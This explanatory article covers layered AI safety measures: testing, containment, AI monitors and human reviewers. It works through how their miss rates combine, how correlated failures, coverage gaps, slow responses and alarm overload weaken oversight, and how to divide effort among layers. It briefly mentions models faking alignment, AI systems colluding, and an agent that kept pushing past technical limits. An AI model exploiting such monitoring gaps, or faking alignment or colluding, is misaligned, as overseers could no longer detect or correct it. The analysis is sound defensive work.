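# Balancing oversight, monitoring and evaluation thresholds in layered AI safety measures

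## What the layers are and how they depend on each other

Companies that build or use advanced AI systems rarely rely on one safeguard. They test a model before they deploy it, limit what it can access, monitor its activity and give people the power to stop it. Each of these is a layer, meaning a safety measure that can stop a harm or reveal it in time for someone to stop it. All the layers that apply to one AI system in one use form its safety stack. Defense in depth is the policy of relying on several layers, so that harm happens only if all of them fail.

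Layers use money, computing power and people's attention, so a company cannot make every layer as strong as possible. It has to choose how strong to make each one given the strength of the others. This is hard to do one layer at a time, because changing one layer changes the work that reaches the next.

### A coding agent inside a company

Suppose a software company lets an AI coding agent work on its internal code. A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit files, run commands and act on the results, sometimes for hours without a human message. Before any engineer uses the agent, the company's safety staff test it on tasks that would reveal dangerous skills or a habit of ignoring instructions. They then confine it to a copy of the code and a few test servers, with no route to customer data. Such technical limits on what an AI system can reach are called containment.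 A monitor, here a second AI model, reads the log of each session and gives it a suspicion score. An engineer on duty reviews the sessions with high scores and can pause the agent or shut it down.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a real system with a similar arrangement of layers. During limited internal use of a model that works alone for very long periods, the company saw unwanted behavior that its existing tests had missed. It paused access, wrote new tests based on those failures, trained the model further and added a monitor that reviews the whole session. If the monitor detects signs that the model is crossing a limit, it can pause the session and alert the user, who reviews the session and can let the work continue if the alarm was false.

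### What the settings mean

Oversight strength is how well a human or AI reviewer judges the material it is given, and whether it has the authority and time to intervene. An engineer who spots a problem at once but needs a manager's permission to stop the agent provides weak oversight when the manager is hard to reach, such as on a Saturday night.

Monitoring coverage is the share of a system's activity that any monitor examines. The detection rate is the share of examined harmful cases that the monitor flags. Suppose the agent runs 1,000 sessions in a day, 20 of them harmful, and the monitor reads a random half. It examines about 10 harmful sessions and, with a detection rate of 90%, flags 9. It misses the other 11, so its miss rate, the share of all harmful cases that a layer fails to stop or flag, is 55% despite the 90% detection rate. If the monitor also flags 49 of the 980 harmless sessions,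 its false-alarm rate, the share of harmless cases that a layer flags, is 5%. The engineer on duty then has 58 alarms to read, only 9 of them for harmful sessions.

Coverage also depends on what counts as a unit of activity. OpenAI found that each step of a long session can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would have approved. A monitor that checks commands one at a time doesn't cover sequences, even if it checks every command.

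The alert threshold is the suspicion score above which a monitor raises an alarm. It applies to every session, and the company can change it in an afternoon if the engineer is getting too many false alarms. The evaluation threshold is the test result at which the company judges that a model needs stronger safeguards or restricted use. It applies to the model as a whole, before use and again after a major change. A badly set alert threshold leads to some missed sessions or wasted hours, while a badly set evaluation threshold leaves every session of that model with the wrong safeguards until someone tests it again. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* points to the company's Preparedness Framework for its deployment criteria. The framework is a policy document that also covers how the company tests models before deployment.

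### Where defense in depth comes from

Drouin, Wagner and colleagues (2016), in *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, trace defense in depth to the military practice of slowing an enemy's advance with several lines instead of one strong one. They find "lines of defense" against reactor accidents in a 1956 letter from the US Atomic Energy Commission. By 1996, the scheme had five levels, from careful design to emergency response outside the plant (International Atomic Energy Agency, *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety*, 1996). The "Swiss cheese" picture of accidents grew out of this nuclear tradition. According to Larouzee and Le Coze (2020), in *Good and bad reasons*, the psychologist James Reason and the nuclear engineer John Wreathall sketched a precursor in 1987, and Rob Lee proposed the cheese image in the early 1990s.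 In the best-known version, from Reason's *Human error* (2000), each layer is a slice with holes that keep opening, shutting and moving, and an accident gets through when the holes in many slices briefly line up.

AI developers adopted defense in depth, at least by name, much later. In *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (October 2023), Ee, O'Brien and colleagues were still urging them to adopt it. In *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), Dung and Mai wrote that the field had once looked for a single very dependable technique but was increasingly layering several. They cited a 2025 Google DeepMind paper that invoked defense in depth against misuse, and OpenAI's statement of principles (consulted in July 2025), which lists it as a core principle borrowed from aerospace, nuclear power and autonomous vehicles. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev,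 Franklin and colleagues, December 2025), also from Google DeepMind, proposed a four-layer version for networks of AI agents, with monitoring and oversight as one of the layers.

### How one layer sets the task of the next

Defence in depth in nuclear safety calls for levels that fail separately. IAEA guidance describes their independence as a key element, since a failure at one level should not spread to the levels behind it. The layers of an AI safety stack can be only partly independent in this way, because they pass work to each other. Nuclear security, which protects plants against intruders, may be the closer model. *The application of Defence in Depth in nuclear security* points out that the barriers around a plant are not independent layers. They detect or delay an intruder, and both functions need a response. A fence that delays a thief for ten minutes does little good if the guards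 take twenty minutes to arrive.

In the coding-agent stack, the chain of dependencies starts with the tests. If they show that the agent is good enough at finding security flaws to exceed the evaluation threshold, the company has the monitor read every session and cuts off the agent's internet access. Below the threshold, the monitor reads half the sessions and the agent keeps its internet access. A test that underrates the agent therefore weakens monitoring too, though the monitor itself hasn't changed, and the engineer on duty has no way of knowing. Test results also go out of date. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), which covers AI systems that use a learned model of their surroundings, recommends rechecking the assumptions behind earlier safeguards at each update.

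What the engineer sees depends in turn on the monitor. At ten minutes per alarm, the 58 alarms in the example take nearly ten hours to review, more than one working day. If the company doubles coverage so that the monitor reads all 1,000 sessions, the monitor flags 18 harmful sessions instead of 9, but it also raises 116 alarms, which take over nineteen hours to review. Unless the company adds reviewers, the engineer will skim, and weaker oversight will offset part of the gain from wider coverage. A higher alert threshold would reduce the number of alarms, but some harmful sessions would no longer reach a reviewer.

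Reason lists untrustworthy alarms among the "latent conditions" of accidents, weaknesses that can lie dormant in an organization for years before they combine with someone's mistake. OpenAI made the first version of its new safeguards deliberately cautious. It has since tuned them to interrupt users less often, and says this has not weakened them.

The reviewer's speed then determines how much containment the company needs. Response time is the time from a harmful action to an intervention that can still limit the harm. Suppose the engineer usually gets to an alarm within forty minutes. That is fast enough if the agent has written a bad change that colleagues will review tomorrow before it goes live, but far too slow if the agent can delete a live database, which takes seconds. In the second case the company has to withhold the permission to delete or make the agent wait for approval. Overseers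 of an AI agent have time to intervene only if someone builds it into the system, whereas reactor operators usually have some already. According to the IAEA, investigations of severe accidents showed that in most cases a substantial period passes before damage to the core becomes unavoidable, and operators can use that period.

Monitoring during use also informs the tests run before it. OpenAI built its new tests from failures it had noticed during monitored use, and it says that improving on those tests led to safer behavior afterwards. To check the new monitoring, it replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had earlier gone wrong. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be of low severity. This is a developer's account of its own system and gives no detection rate, and OpenAI notes that a replay does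 not always reproduce the original behavior. It is still decent evidence that testing before use cannot replace monitoring during use.

Because the layers depend so much on each other, a company can hardly justify one threshold by itself. Reading half the sessions is reasonable or reckless depending on the tests, the permissions and the engineer's working hours. The usual way to defend all the layers together is a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a stated context.

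### Four ways to misconfigure a stack

A stack is misconfigured when its layers are in place but their settings leave a gap that no layer closes. A layer may not cover some activities, or it may be too weak for the model, too slow, or dependent on the same thing as another layer.

A layer is often missing from only some of an agent's sessions. The company's monitor might read every session that an engineer starts by hand but none that a script starts overnight, which would leave the overnight sessions with three layers instead of four. Under IAEA guidance, having several elements of defense in depth does not justify running a plant while one of them is missing. By that rule, the company would stop the overnight sessions until the monitor covered them, however good its containment was.

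A layer can also be in place everywhere and still be too weak for the model it contains. Nuclear engineers match the number and strength of their lines of defense to the hazard, which depends on factors such as the amount and type of radioactive material in the installation. An AI company's hazard changes whenever it installs a new model, but its containment may stay the same. OpenAI saw this with its long-running model. Earlier models had stopped and returned to the user when they hit a technical limit, while the new one often kept trying. The limits had looked sufficient partly because the earlier models gave up.

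Slowness is harder to see in a company's figures, because a late layer can still have an excellent detection rate. If the monitor scores the day's sessions in one batch at midnight, it may flag every harmful deletion, but twelve hours after the data has gone. It no longer works as a safety layer against deletions, because nobody can stop them by then, though it remains useful against harms that build up over days. *Towards Safe World Models* describes the requirement as a link between layers, in which an alarm has to invoke someone's authority to act within the time available.

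The remaining fault is shared dependence, which can go unnoticed when every layer looks strong. Correlated failure means that layers miss the same cases more often than chance would predict. Dung and Mai compare the two extremes using ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, the miss rates multiply and all ten fail together once in ten billion cases, but if the safeguards always fail together, they do so one time in ten. A common cause is a single fault that weakens several layers, or several organizations, at once. Ee and colleagues give the example of an American bomber that broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961. The break-up and fall disabled three of the four safety mechanisms on one of its nuclear bombs, and the fourth held.

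Layers in an AI stack often share a model. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) argues that if a company uses one model family to write, guard and test its code, the three stages will tend to miss the same flaws. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) advises against using a model to guard itself, and counts a model with extra safety training as one layer, however thorough the training. Adding a second vendor helps less than one would hope, because AI judges from different vendors also tend to fail together, a result that *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (2026) reproduces.

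*Towards Safe World Models* calls for safeguards that rest on partly independent observations, models and authority. For the coding agent, that might mean a monitor from another model family, logs that the agent cannot write to, and an engineer who does not answer to the team waiting for the code. Some companies, though, will have only one model good enough to act as monitor. The IAEA guidance covers a comparable case. Independent levels of defense may not be feasible against the sudden failure of a reactor's pressure vessel, so the guidance recommends several precautions in design and operation instead, including extra margins of safety. For the coding agent, the extra margin would most naturally come from containment, by giving the agent fewer permissions than its test results alone would justify.

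## How the miss rates of layers combine

The value of a second layer depends on whether it can make up for a failure of the first. Containment can keep a coding agent away from customer data even if the monitor has noticed nothing. The miss rates of layers that back each other up like this multiply. The engineer on duty sees only the sessions that the monitor flags, and so cannot make up for the monitor's misses. When steps depend on each other in this way, their success rates multiply, and multiplying their miss rates instead would badly overrate the stack.

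### Layers that back each other up

Two layers are redundant if either of them can stop a harm alone. The harm then gets through only if both miss it. If the layers fail independently, so that a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more or less likely, their miss rates multiply. The rule extends to any number of layers:

miss rate of the stack = m₁ × m₂ × … × mₙ

If layers fail independently, their miss rates multiply. Containment that fails to block 10% of harmful actions, followed by a code review that misses 20% of them, would let 2% through. Many poor layers can therefore beat one good one. If Dung and Mai's ten safeguards, each failing one time in ten, were independent, they would all fail together a hundred million times less often than a single safeguard that fails one time in a hundred. The 2023 blog post *The solution to alignment is many not one* had already made this case for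 AI alignment, but its formula mistakenly multiplies the layers' chances of success instead of their chances of failure.

A layer's miss rate should be multiplied with the others only for harms the layer can detect or block. Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with an AI assistant whose layers have made-up detection rates. When a user types in a harmful request, the model refuses 60% of the time, a filter on incoming requests catches 70%, and a filter on the answers catches 50%. Together they let through 0.40 × 0.30 × 0.50, or 6%. When a user asks for a document they have no right to see, these three layers miss every request. Only the fourth layer, a check of the user's access rights, catches such requests, and it lets 2% through. A company therefore needs a separate miss rate for each kind of harm it worries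 about.

Adding layers also increases false alarms. As *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* points out, a stack misses a harmful case only if every layer misses it, but any one layer can raise a false alarm. Three independent layers that each flag 5% of harmless cases will together flag 1 − 0.95³, or 14.3%, of them. In the assistant example, the two filters wrongly block 4.9% of legitimate requests. When false-alarm rates are low, each new layer adds nearly its full rate to the total, and someone has to handle the extra false alarms.

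### Steps that must all succeed

A monitor stops a harm only if it examines the harmful activity, flags it and gets a response in time. Failure at any one step is enough to let the harm happen, so the success rates multiply:

chance of stopping the harm = coverage × detection rate × chance of a timely response

Suppose the software company's monitor examines 99.9% of the agent's activity and flags 60% of the harmful cases it examines, and the engineer responds in time to half of those alarms. The company then stops only about 30% of the harms (0.999 × 0.60 × 0.50), despite monitoring nearly all of the agent's activity.

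| Setting | Coverage | Detection rate | Timely response | Harms stopped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Perfect coverage | 1.000 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 30% |
| Better detection | 0.999 | 0.90 | 0.50 | 45% |
| Faster response | 0.999 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 48% |

Dividing the current share of harms stopped by a step's success rate gives the share that would be stopped if that step never failed. Perfect coverage would stop three more harms in every 10,000. A response that always came in time would double the share stopped, from 30% to 60%, while perfect detection would raise it to 50%. Which improvement to choose also depends on what each one costs.

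The monitor and the engineer together form one layer with a miss rate of 70%. Someone who treated them as redundant would multiply their miss rates, 0.40 × 0.50, and wrongly conclude that only 20% of harms get through. The combined 70% can be multiplied by the miss rate of a truly redundant layer. If containment independently misses 10% of harms, the stack misses 7%. Raising timely response to 0.80 would reduce this to 5.2%.

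Multiplying average rates can also mislead, because the product is exact only if each rate refers to the cases that the previous step passed on. Suppose coverage is complete, and half of all harms happen by day and half by night. The engineer responds in time to 90% of daytime alarms but only 10% of those at night, which averages 50%. The monitor flags 40% of harms by day and 80% at night, when there is less other activity to obscure them, which averages 60%. Multiplying the averages gives 30% as the share of harms that are flagged and responded to in time. The true figure is 22%, because the monitor flags more harms at night, when the engineer is asleep and less likely to respond in time. The formula should use the response rate for harmful sessions that the monitor flagged, which is about 37%.

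Engineers who protect buildings against intruders have made calculations of this kind for decades. *EASI* (Bennett, 1977) presented a method for estimating the probability that guards respond in time to interrupt an intruder, based on detection, assessment, communication, delay and response time. Engineers in that field usually count a detector only if it goes off while the intruder still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive.

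The same rule shows how the two structures fit together in an AI stack. Suppose an agent would take sixty minutes to complete a harmful task, and the monitor checks its work after five, twenty and fifty minutes. Each check has an independent 50% chance of detecting the problem, so together they have an 87.5% chance. But if the engineer takes thirty minutes to respond, the check at fifty minutes comes too late, and the chance of detecting the problem in time falls to 75%. If the engineer takes forty-five minutes, only the first check is early enough, and the chance falls to 50%. Short-staffing the engineer's post could therefore lose the company most of the benefit of two checks, even if the monitor stays the same.

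### When layers miss the same cases

Multiplying miss rates assumes independence, and correlated failure can make the true result much worse. For two layers with the same miss rate p, the correction is short. Score each layer 1 for a case it misses and 0 for a case it catches. The correlation between the two scores, φ (phi), is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the layers always miss the same cases. It equals the covariance of the scores divided by their variance. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p², and the variance is p(1 − p), so rearranging gives:

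joint miss rate = p² + φp(1 − p)

If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases and their misses are independent, they jointly miss 1%. If the correlation between their misses (φ) is 0.4, they jointly miss 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.09, or 4.6%, so a case missed by one layer has a 46% chance of being missed by the other. This much correlation seems realistic. In *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, two AI judges each missed 10.5% of harmful actions and jointly missed 5.2%, compared with the 1.1% expected if their misses were independent.

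Correlation between layers raises their joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are accurate than when they are poor. Two independent layers that each miss 1% of cases jointly miss one in 10,000, but with φ at 0.4 they miss about 41 in 10,000. When two layers have equal miss rates, the second misses at least a share φ of what the first missed, however accurate both are. At a φ of 0.4, adding the second layer therefore reduces the miss rate by at most a factor of 2.5.

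Layers can be correlated even if they have no code, supplier or staff in common, because some cases are hard for all of them. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* explains this with a model that Eckhardt and Lee developed for software reliability. In that model, the joint miss rate of two layers is the product of their average miss rates plus a covariance, which is positive when the cases hard for one layer tend to be hard for the other.

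Suppose one harmful case in five is hard to detect. Every layer misses half of the hard cases and none of the easy ones, so each has a miss rate of 10%. Even if the layers make independent errors on the hard cases, two layers together miss a quarter of them, which is 5% of all harmful cases. A third layer reduces the miss rate to 2.5%, and each further layer halves it again. Ten layers would miss about one harmful case in 5,000, compared with one in ten billion if all their misses were independent.

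The remedy is to choose layers whose hard cases differ. If the second layer's hard cases were a different fifth of the total, the two layers would never miss the same case, so their combined miss rate would be lower than if they failed independently. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites a theoretical result by Littlewood and Miller that deliberately different methods can do better than independence. It also proposes a way to measure correlated failures when one AI model writes code and another checks it. Testers plant flaws from an unrelated source and compare the checker's miss rate on those with its miss rate on the writer's own flaws. If the checker misses the writer's flaws more often, the two models' failures are correlated.

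Adding a weaker layer can therefore lower the joint miss rate more than adding a stronger one. Dung and Mai argue that researchers should often favor a safety technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques over a more reliable one that tends to fail when they do. With unequal miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate is p₁p₂ + φ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)). If the first layer misses 10% of cases, adding a second that misses 5%, with φ = 0.4, gives a joint miss rate of 3.1%, while adding one that misses 20% but fails independently gives 2%.

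However, a low φ does not prove that layers are independent when their miss rates are far apart. Suppose one layer misses 5% of cases and another misses 50%, including everything the first misses. The second layer adds no protection, yet φ is only 0.23, the highest value possible with those miss rates. A company that looks only at φ could mistake complete dependence for a mild correlation, so it should also look at the joint miss rate.

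φ can also change. *The solution to alignment is many not one* warns that a sufficiently powerful misaligned system could defeat every safeguard at once, which would push φ toward 1. It responds that such a system would not know exactly which safeguards it faced. That may well help, but it gives a developer no basis for choosing a value of φ.

### Do alignment techniques fail together?

Dung and Mai ask how much failures overlap among techniques meant to make AI systems safe through training or design. They have no joint failure rates, so they reason about the conditions under which each technique might fail.

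The comparison covers seven techniques. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a model on human ratings of its outputs, and reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) replaces or supplements those ratings with ones from an AI system. Weak-to-strong generalization trains a strong model on the judgments of a weaker supervisor. In debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge. In iterated amplification, a human splits hard tasks into parts that weaker AI systems can solve, and those systems then learn from the combined result. Representation engineering finds and alters the patterns inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own.

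Their table sets these techniques against seven general failure modes. Arranged by failure mode, it comes out as follows.

| Failure mode | Techniques prone to it | Unclear |
|---|---|---|
| Developers will not accept the cost in money or performance (the "safety tax") | Scientist AI, iterated amplification | Debate |
| AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
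| Models start pretending to be aligned early in development | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, representation engineering | None |
| AI systems collude | RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | Scientist AI |
| Training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, causes broad misbehavior | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
| Judging a task is not much easier than doing it | RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong, debate | None |
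| Models generalize from alignment training in dangerous ways | All except Scientist AI | None |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalization are cheap and fit the way companies already train models, but they share five of the seven failure modes. Adding the other two to RLHF addresses none of RLHF's failure modes. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, since the only failure mode they clearly share is dangerous generalization. Dung and Mai therefore recommend more research on combining them, though they know of no highly capable general system trained with debate.

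Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest failure modes, but developers may find them too expensive to use. Expense that limits adoption reduces protection as low coverage does in the monitoring formula, because a technique protects only the systems that use it. The case for both techniques is also less certain than Dung and Mai's table suggests. They write in the text that iterated amplification may be prone to deception and collusion, but the table lists neither as a failure mode for it. They also count capability jumps as a failure mode of Scientist AI in the text, but mark this as "unclear" in the table.

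A developer could not simply stack all seven techniques. RLHF, RLAIF, weak-to-strong generalization and representation engineering combine easily in today's training process. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model learns its abilities and its alignment together, and Scientist AI needs a new architecture.

The larger limitation is that a conceptual comparison cannot provide a value for φ. Dung and Mai call a condition a failure mode if the technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under it. They don't estimate how likely the condition is, or how often the technique would then fail. Suppose a condition affects 20% of cases, and two techniques each fail in half of those cases and nowhere else, so each has a miss rate of 10%. The entries in the table would be the same however the failures overlap, but the joint miss rate would be 10% if the techniques fail in the same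 half, 5% if they fail independently within the condition, and zero if they fail in opposite halves.

Foom, which interviewed Dung about the study, reported that in certain foreseeable scenarios the usual methods "all tend to fail simultaneously". The table supports only the weaker claim that most of these methods share conditions under which each might fail. Dung and Mai call the analysis highly exploratory and expect evidence to change it. They also leave out monitoring and safety tests, which they consider promising additions because those work so differently from the methods they analyze. For the coding agent, their argument is a good reason not to count several kinds of training as several independent layers. It offers little guidance on whether the monitor, the containment and the engineer would fail together.

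### Do small gaps in coverage compound?

McCann (2026) argues in *The Two Boundaries* that a coverage gap of 1% is too large for agents because they routinely take hundreds or thousands of actions in one task, whereas a gap of 0.1% seemed trivial in the monitoring example. McCann, who works for the software company Mashin, reasons that if a monitor covers 99% of an agent's actions and the gaps are independent, the chance that at least one of n actions escapes the monitor is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. This is 63% for 100 actions and 99.996% for 1,000.

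The arithmetic is correct, but it covers all unobserved actions, and harm requires at least one of them to be harmful. Almost all of them may be harmless. Suppose one action in 10,000 is harmful, and harmful actions are no more likely than others to go unobserved. The chance that a session of 100 actions contains an unobserved harmful action is then about one in 10,000, compared with a 63% chance that it contains an unobserved action of any kind. If a session contains exactly one harmful action, the chance that this action goes unobserved is 1%, however many harmless actions the session also contains.

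When a session contains several harmful actions, the miss rate depends on whether each does damage alone. Suppose there are five, the monitor covers 99% of actions and flags 60% of the harmful ones it covers, and the response is always immediate. If each action is a separate harm, the monitor misses at least one of them 93% of the time. Perfect coverage would only lower this to 92%, because most misses come from weak detection. But if the five actions are steps toward a single harm, and catching any one prevents it, each additional step gives the monitor another chance to prevent it. The monitor misses all five only 1.1% of the time, assuming its misses are independent.

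The assumption that gaps are independent is also doubtful. McCann begins with a monitor that covers 99% of "effect pathways", the routes by which an agent can affect the world, and then applies that figure to individual actions. But an agent might use the unmonitored 1% of routes for a fifth of its work, or never. Gaps can also cover whole sessions. If the monitor skips one session in a hundred completely, the chance that a given session contains an unobserved action is only 1%, whatever its length. However, the chance that the monitor misses every step of a five-step harm is also one in a hundred, compared with one in ten billion if the gaps were scattered independently. McCann's formula therefore overstates how many sessions such a gap affects, while the 99% figure alone does not show how serious the gap is in those sessions.

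A small coverage gap matters more if harmful actions are more likely than others to fall into it, for example because it consists of a new tool that nobody has tested yet. It also matters more if a single missed action would be a catastrophe. For ordinary harms, a daily count shows how much the gap matters. Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, ten of them harmful. Monitoring covers 99% of actions and detects 60% of the harmful ones it covers, and the company responds in time to half of the alarms. On average, the company fails to stop about seven of the ten harmful actions. The coverage gap accounts for 0.1 of these, weak detection for about four and late responses for about three.

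McCann proposes sending every action through a single gate, which either performs the action or refuses it. This would close the coverage gap, and because the gate decides before anything happens, no response could come too late. If the gate recognized the same 60% of harmful actions as the monitor, the company would stop six of the ten harms a day instead of three. Stopping the other four would depend on the quality of the gate's rules, and McCann acknowledges that a gate with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully.

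## Models for dividing effort and setting alert thresholds

The product formulas alone do not support balancing the layers. If redundant layers fail independently, halving any one miss rate halves the total. For example, if containment misses 10% of harmful actions and code review misses 20%, halving either rate lowers the total from 2% to 1%. The company should buy whichever halving is cheaper, even if that layer is already the stronger one.

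Cutting a miss rate by a given number of percentage points helps more in the stronger layer. Taking five points off containment's miss rate lowers the total from 2% to 1%, while taking five points off the review's lowers it only to 1.5%. The opposite is true of the necessary steps inside a layer, where the weakest step has the most room for gain, as timely response did in the monitoring example. A company that wants to even out its safety measures should therefore start with those steps.

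### When spreading effort pays

Splitting a budget across redundant layers works better than spending it all on one when each further improvement to a layer costs more than the last. Suppose the first halving of a layer's miss rate costs $100,000, the second $200,000 and the third $400,000. With $600,000, the company can halve the miss rates of two layers twice each, which divides the combined miss rate by 16. The same money spent on a single layer pays for two halvings and part of a third, which divides the combined rate by less than 8. If every halving cost $100,000, the money would pay for six, which would divide the combined rate by 64 however they were split among the layers.

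Correlated failure is another reason to spread effort. Suppose two AI monitors each miss 10% of harmful sessions, including the same 4% that neither can recognize, and they fail independently on the rest. Together they miss about 4.4%. Halving one monitor's other misses lowers this only to 4.2%, whereas adding containment that independently blocks half of all harms lowers it to 2.2%. Adding more copies of the same monitor would not help much either. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two researchers at the US Federal Reserve, calculates how much noise remains after averaging several monitors' scores. If the monitors' errors have a correlation of 0.4, averaging ten monitors leaves 46% of a single monitor's error variance, and adding more cannot reduce it below 40%. This is a reason for spending on a different kind of layer, which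 is not quite the same as dividing money evenly among existing layers.

The case for balance is clearest when some layers cannot detect some threats. Suppose half of all harms can be detected only by the monitor and the other half only by an access check. The overall miss rate is then the average of the two layers' miss rates, not their product. If the monitor misses 10% of its half and the access check misses 40% of its own, 25% of all harms get through. Halving the monitor's miss rate reduces this to 22.5%, while halving the access check's reduces it to 15%, so the usual advice to fix the weakest layer is right in this case.

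### Equalizing the return on each dollar

Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, give a general rule for dividing a budget. They split the expected loss from each decision into three factors:

expected loss = P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H]

P(F) is the chance that the system fails. P(H | F, A) is the chance that a failure leads to harm, given the automation level A, which runs from 0 to 1. E[S | H] is the average severity of a harm. Better testing and training reduce P(F), while oversight and other controls on execution reduce P(H | F, A). Under the model's rule, the company moves money between these two kinds of spending until the last dollar in each reduces the expected loss by the same amount.

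They illustrate the three factors with an imaginary lender whose AI system handles 1,000 credit applications a month. The system fails on 3% of them, 85% of failures cause harm, and each harm costs $50,000, so the lender expects to lose $1,275,000 a month. Human review of the larger approvals cuts the share of failures that cause harm to 15% and the expected loss to $225,000. The review costs $100,000 a month, so the expected net saving is $950,000 a month.

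The lender should spend each additional dollar where it reduces losses most. Suppose another $10,000 a month spent on testing would cut the failure rate from 3% to 2.7%, saving $22,500, while the same amount spent on review would cut the share of failures that cause harm from 15% to 14%, saving $15,000. The lender should put the money into testing, and keep doing so until the return on further testing falls to that on review. Severity multiplies both savings equally, so it affects how much the lender should spend in total but not how to divide it, unless reviewers are especially good at catching the most expensive failures.

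The model assumes that harm comes only from failures and that the automation level does not change how often the system fails. Srivastava and Sah doubt the second assumption in their main case, Knight Capital, a trading firm that lost $440 million in 45 minutes in 2012 after deploying faulty software. They suggest that high automation may have discouraged testing there. The channels in an AI stack can also affect each other through monitoring, as when OpenAI built new tests from failures it had noticed in monitored use.

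A more serious problem is that the rule can select the worst division of the budget. Srivastava and Sah say they assume diminishing returns, but their stated condition requires only that more money lowers each probability. Suppose both probabilities start at 50%, and every $100,000 takes ten percentage points off either one. With $400,000, an even split gives 30% × 30%, or 9%. This satisfies the rule, because the next dollar would achieve the same in either channel. But the even split is the worst possible division, and spending everything on one channel gives 10% × 50%, or 5%. The rule is safe to follow only when each successive halving of a probability costs more than the last, as in the $600,000 example.

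Srivastava and Sah also conclude that a high chance of failures turning into harm should shift money toward oversight, but their equation does not imply this. Taking a point off one probability helps more when the other is larger, so preventing failures becomes more valuable when 85% of them cause harm. Oversight may still be the better purchase where a company has neglected it, because the first improvements are often cheap, but that reason concerns costs rather than the chance of harm. In their Knight Capital calculation, stronger oversight lowers the expected loss to about $74 million and stronger testing lowers it to $45 million. Neither figure deserves much weight, because both rest on assumed effects and on a 98% failure probability that Srivastava and Sah worked out from a single actual loss.

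### Dividing an error allowance

A company can also divide permitted errors instead of money. Li (2026), in *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents*, studied a chain of two AI steps. The first classifies network traffic, and the second identifies the type of attack. The operator sets a limit, say 10%, on the share of cases in which either step rules out the right answer, and splits that limit between the steps.

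If each step guarantees only its own average error rate, the total error rate is at most the sum of the steps' allowances. That limit is 10% whether the operator splits it 5 and 5 or 7 and 3, so an even split offers no better guarantee. An even split is best only if each step is also guaranteed to stay within its allowance among the cases the earlier steps got right. The chain then handles at least 90.25% of cases correctly (0.95 × 0.95) with the even split and at least 90.21% (0.93 × 0.97) with the 7 and 3 split, a difference of four cases in 10,000.

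Li compared the splits on twelve combinations of model and dataset. With a total allowance of 5%, the even split kept the right answer at both steps in 96.7% of cases, compared with 96.1% and 95.9% for two uneven splits. With an allowance of 10%, it tied with one uneven split at 92.3% and beat the other by half a percentage point. Li did not check whether the stronger guarantee held, so the experiment shows only that an even split is a reasonable default for this chain. The result has little bearing on how to divide a safety budget, because Li's model does not include costs.

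Li's analysis of correlation is more useful. Correlated failures hurt redundant layers but help a chain of steps that must all work. If two steps each fail 5% of the time, a chain that needs both fails in 9.75% of cases when their failures are independent, and in 8.3% when the correlation is about 0.3. If the same two are redundant layers, the correlation raises the rate at which both fail from 0.25% to 1.7%. For given failure rates, a company is therefore better off if its monitor and its containment fail on different sessions, because either can back up the other, and if its monitor and the engineer who answers the alarms fail on the same sessions, because both are needed.

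### Matching the alert threshold to the reviewers

The alert threshold also affects how reviewers divide their effort, because they have limited time to read alarms. Suppose the company's agents now run 100,000 sessions a day, 10 of them harmful, and the reviewers can read 200 alarms. A sensitive monitor with a 90% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate raises about 1,009 alarms, 9 of them for harmful sessions. If the reviewers pick 200 at random, they read about 1.8 of those 9 on average. A strict monitor with a 70% detection rate and a 0.1% false-alarm rate raises about 107 alarms, so the reviewers can read them all, including the 7 for harmful sessions.

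| Monitor | Detection rate | False-alarm rate | Alarms a day | Harmful sessions reviewed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 90% | 1% | 1,009 | 1.8 |
| Sensitive, with perfect detection | 100% | 1% | 1,010 | 2.0 |
| Sensitive, with half the false alarms | 90% | 0.5% | 509 | 3.5 |
| Strict | 70% | 0.1% | 107 | 7.0 |

Perfect detection by the sensitive monitor would barely increase the number of harmful sessions reviewed, while halving its false alarms would nearly double that number. Reviewers would have to read about 785 alarms a day to reach 7 harmful sessions with the sensitive monitor as it is.

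Anyone choosing between the two monitors by benchmark score could easily pick the wrong one. The F1 score, a common measure of accuracy, combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are correct. On a test set where half the sessions are harmful, the sensitive monitor would score 0.94 and the strict one 0.82. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) warns that benchmarks contain far more harmful cases than real use does, so F1 is a poor guide to how a monitor will perform in deployment.

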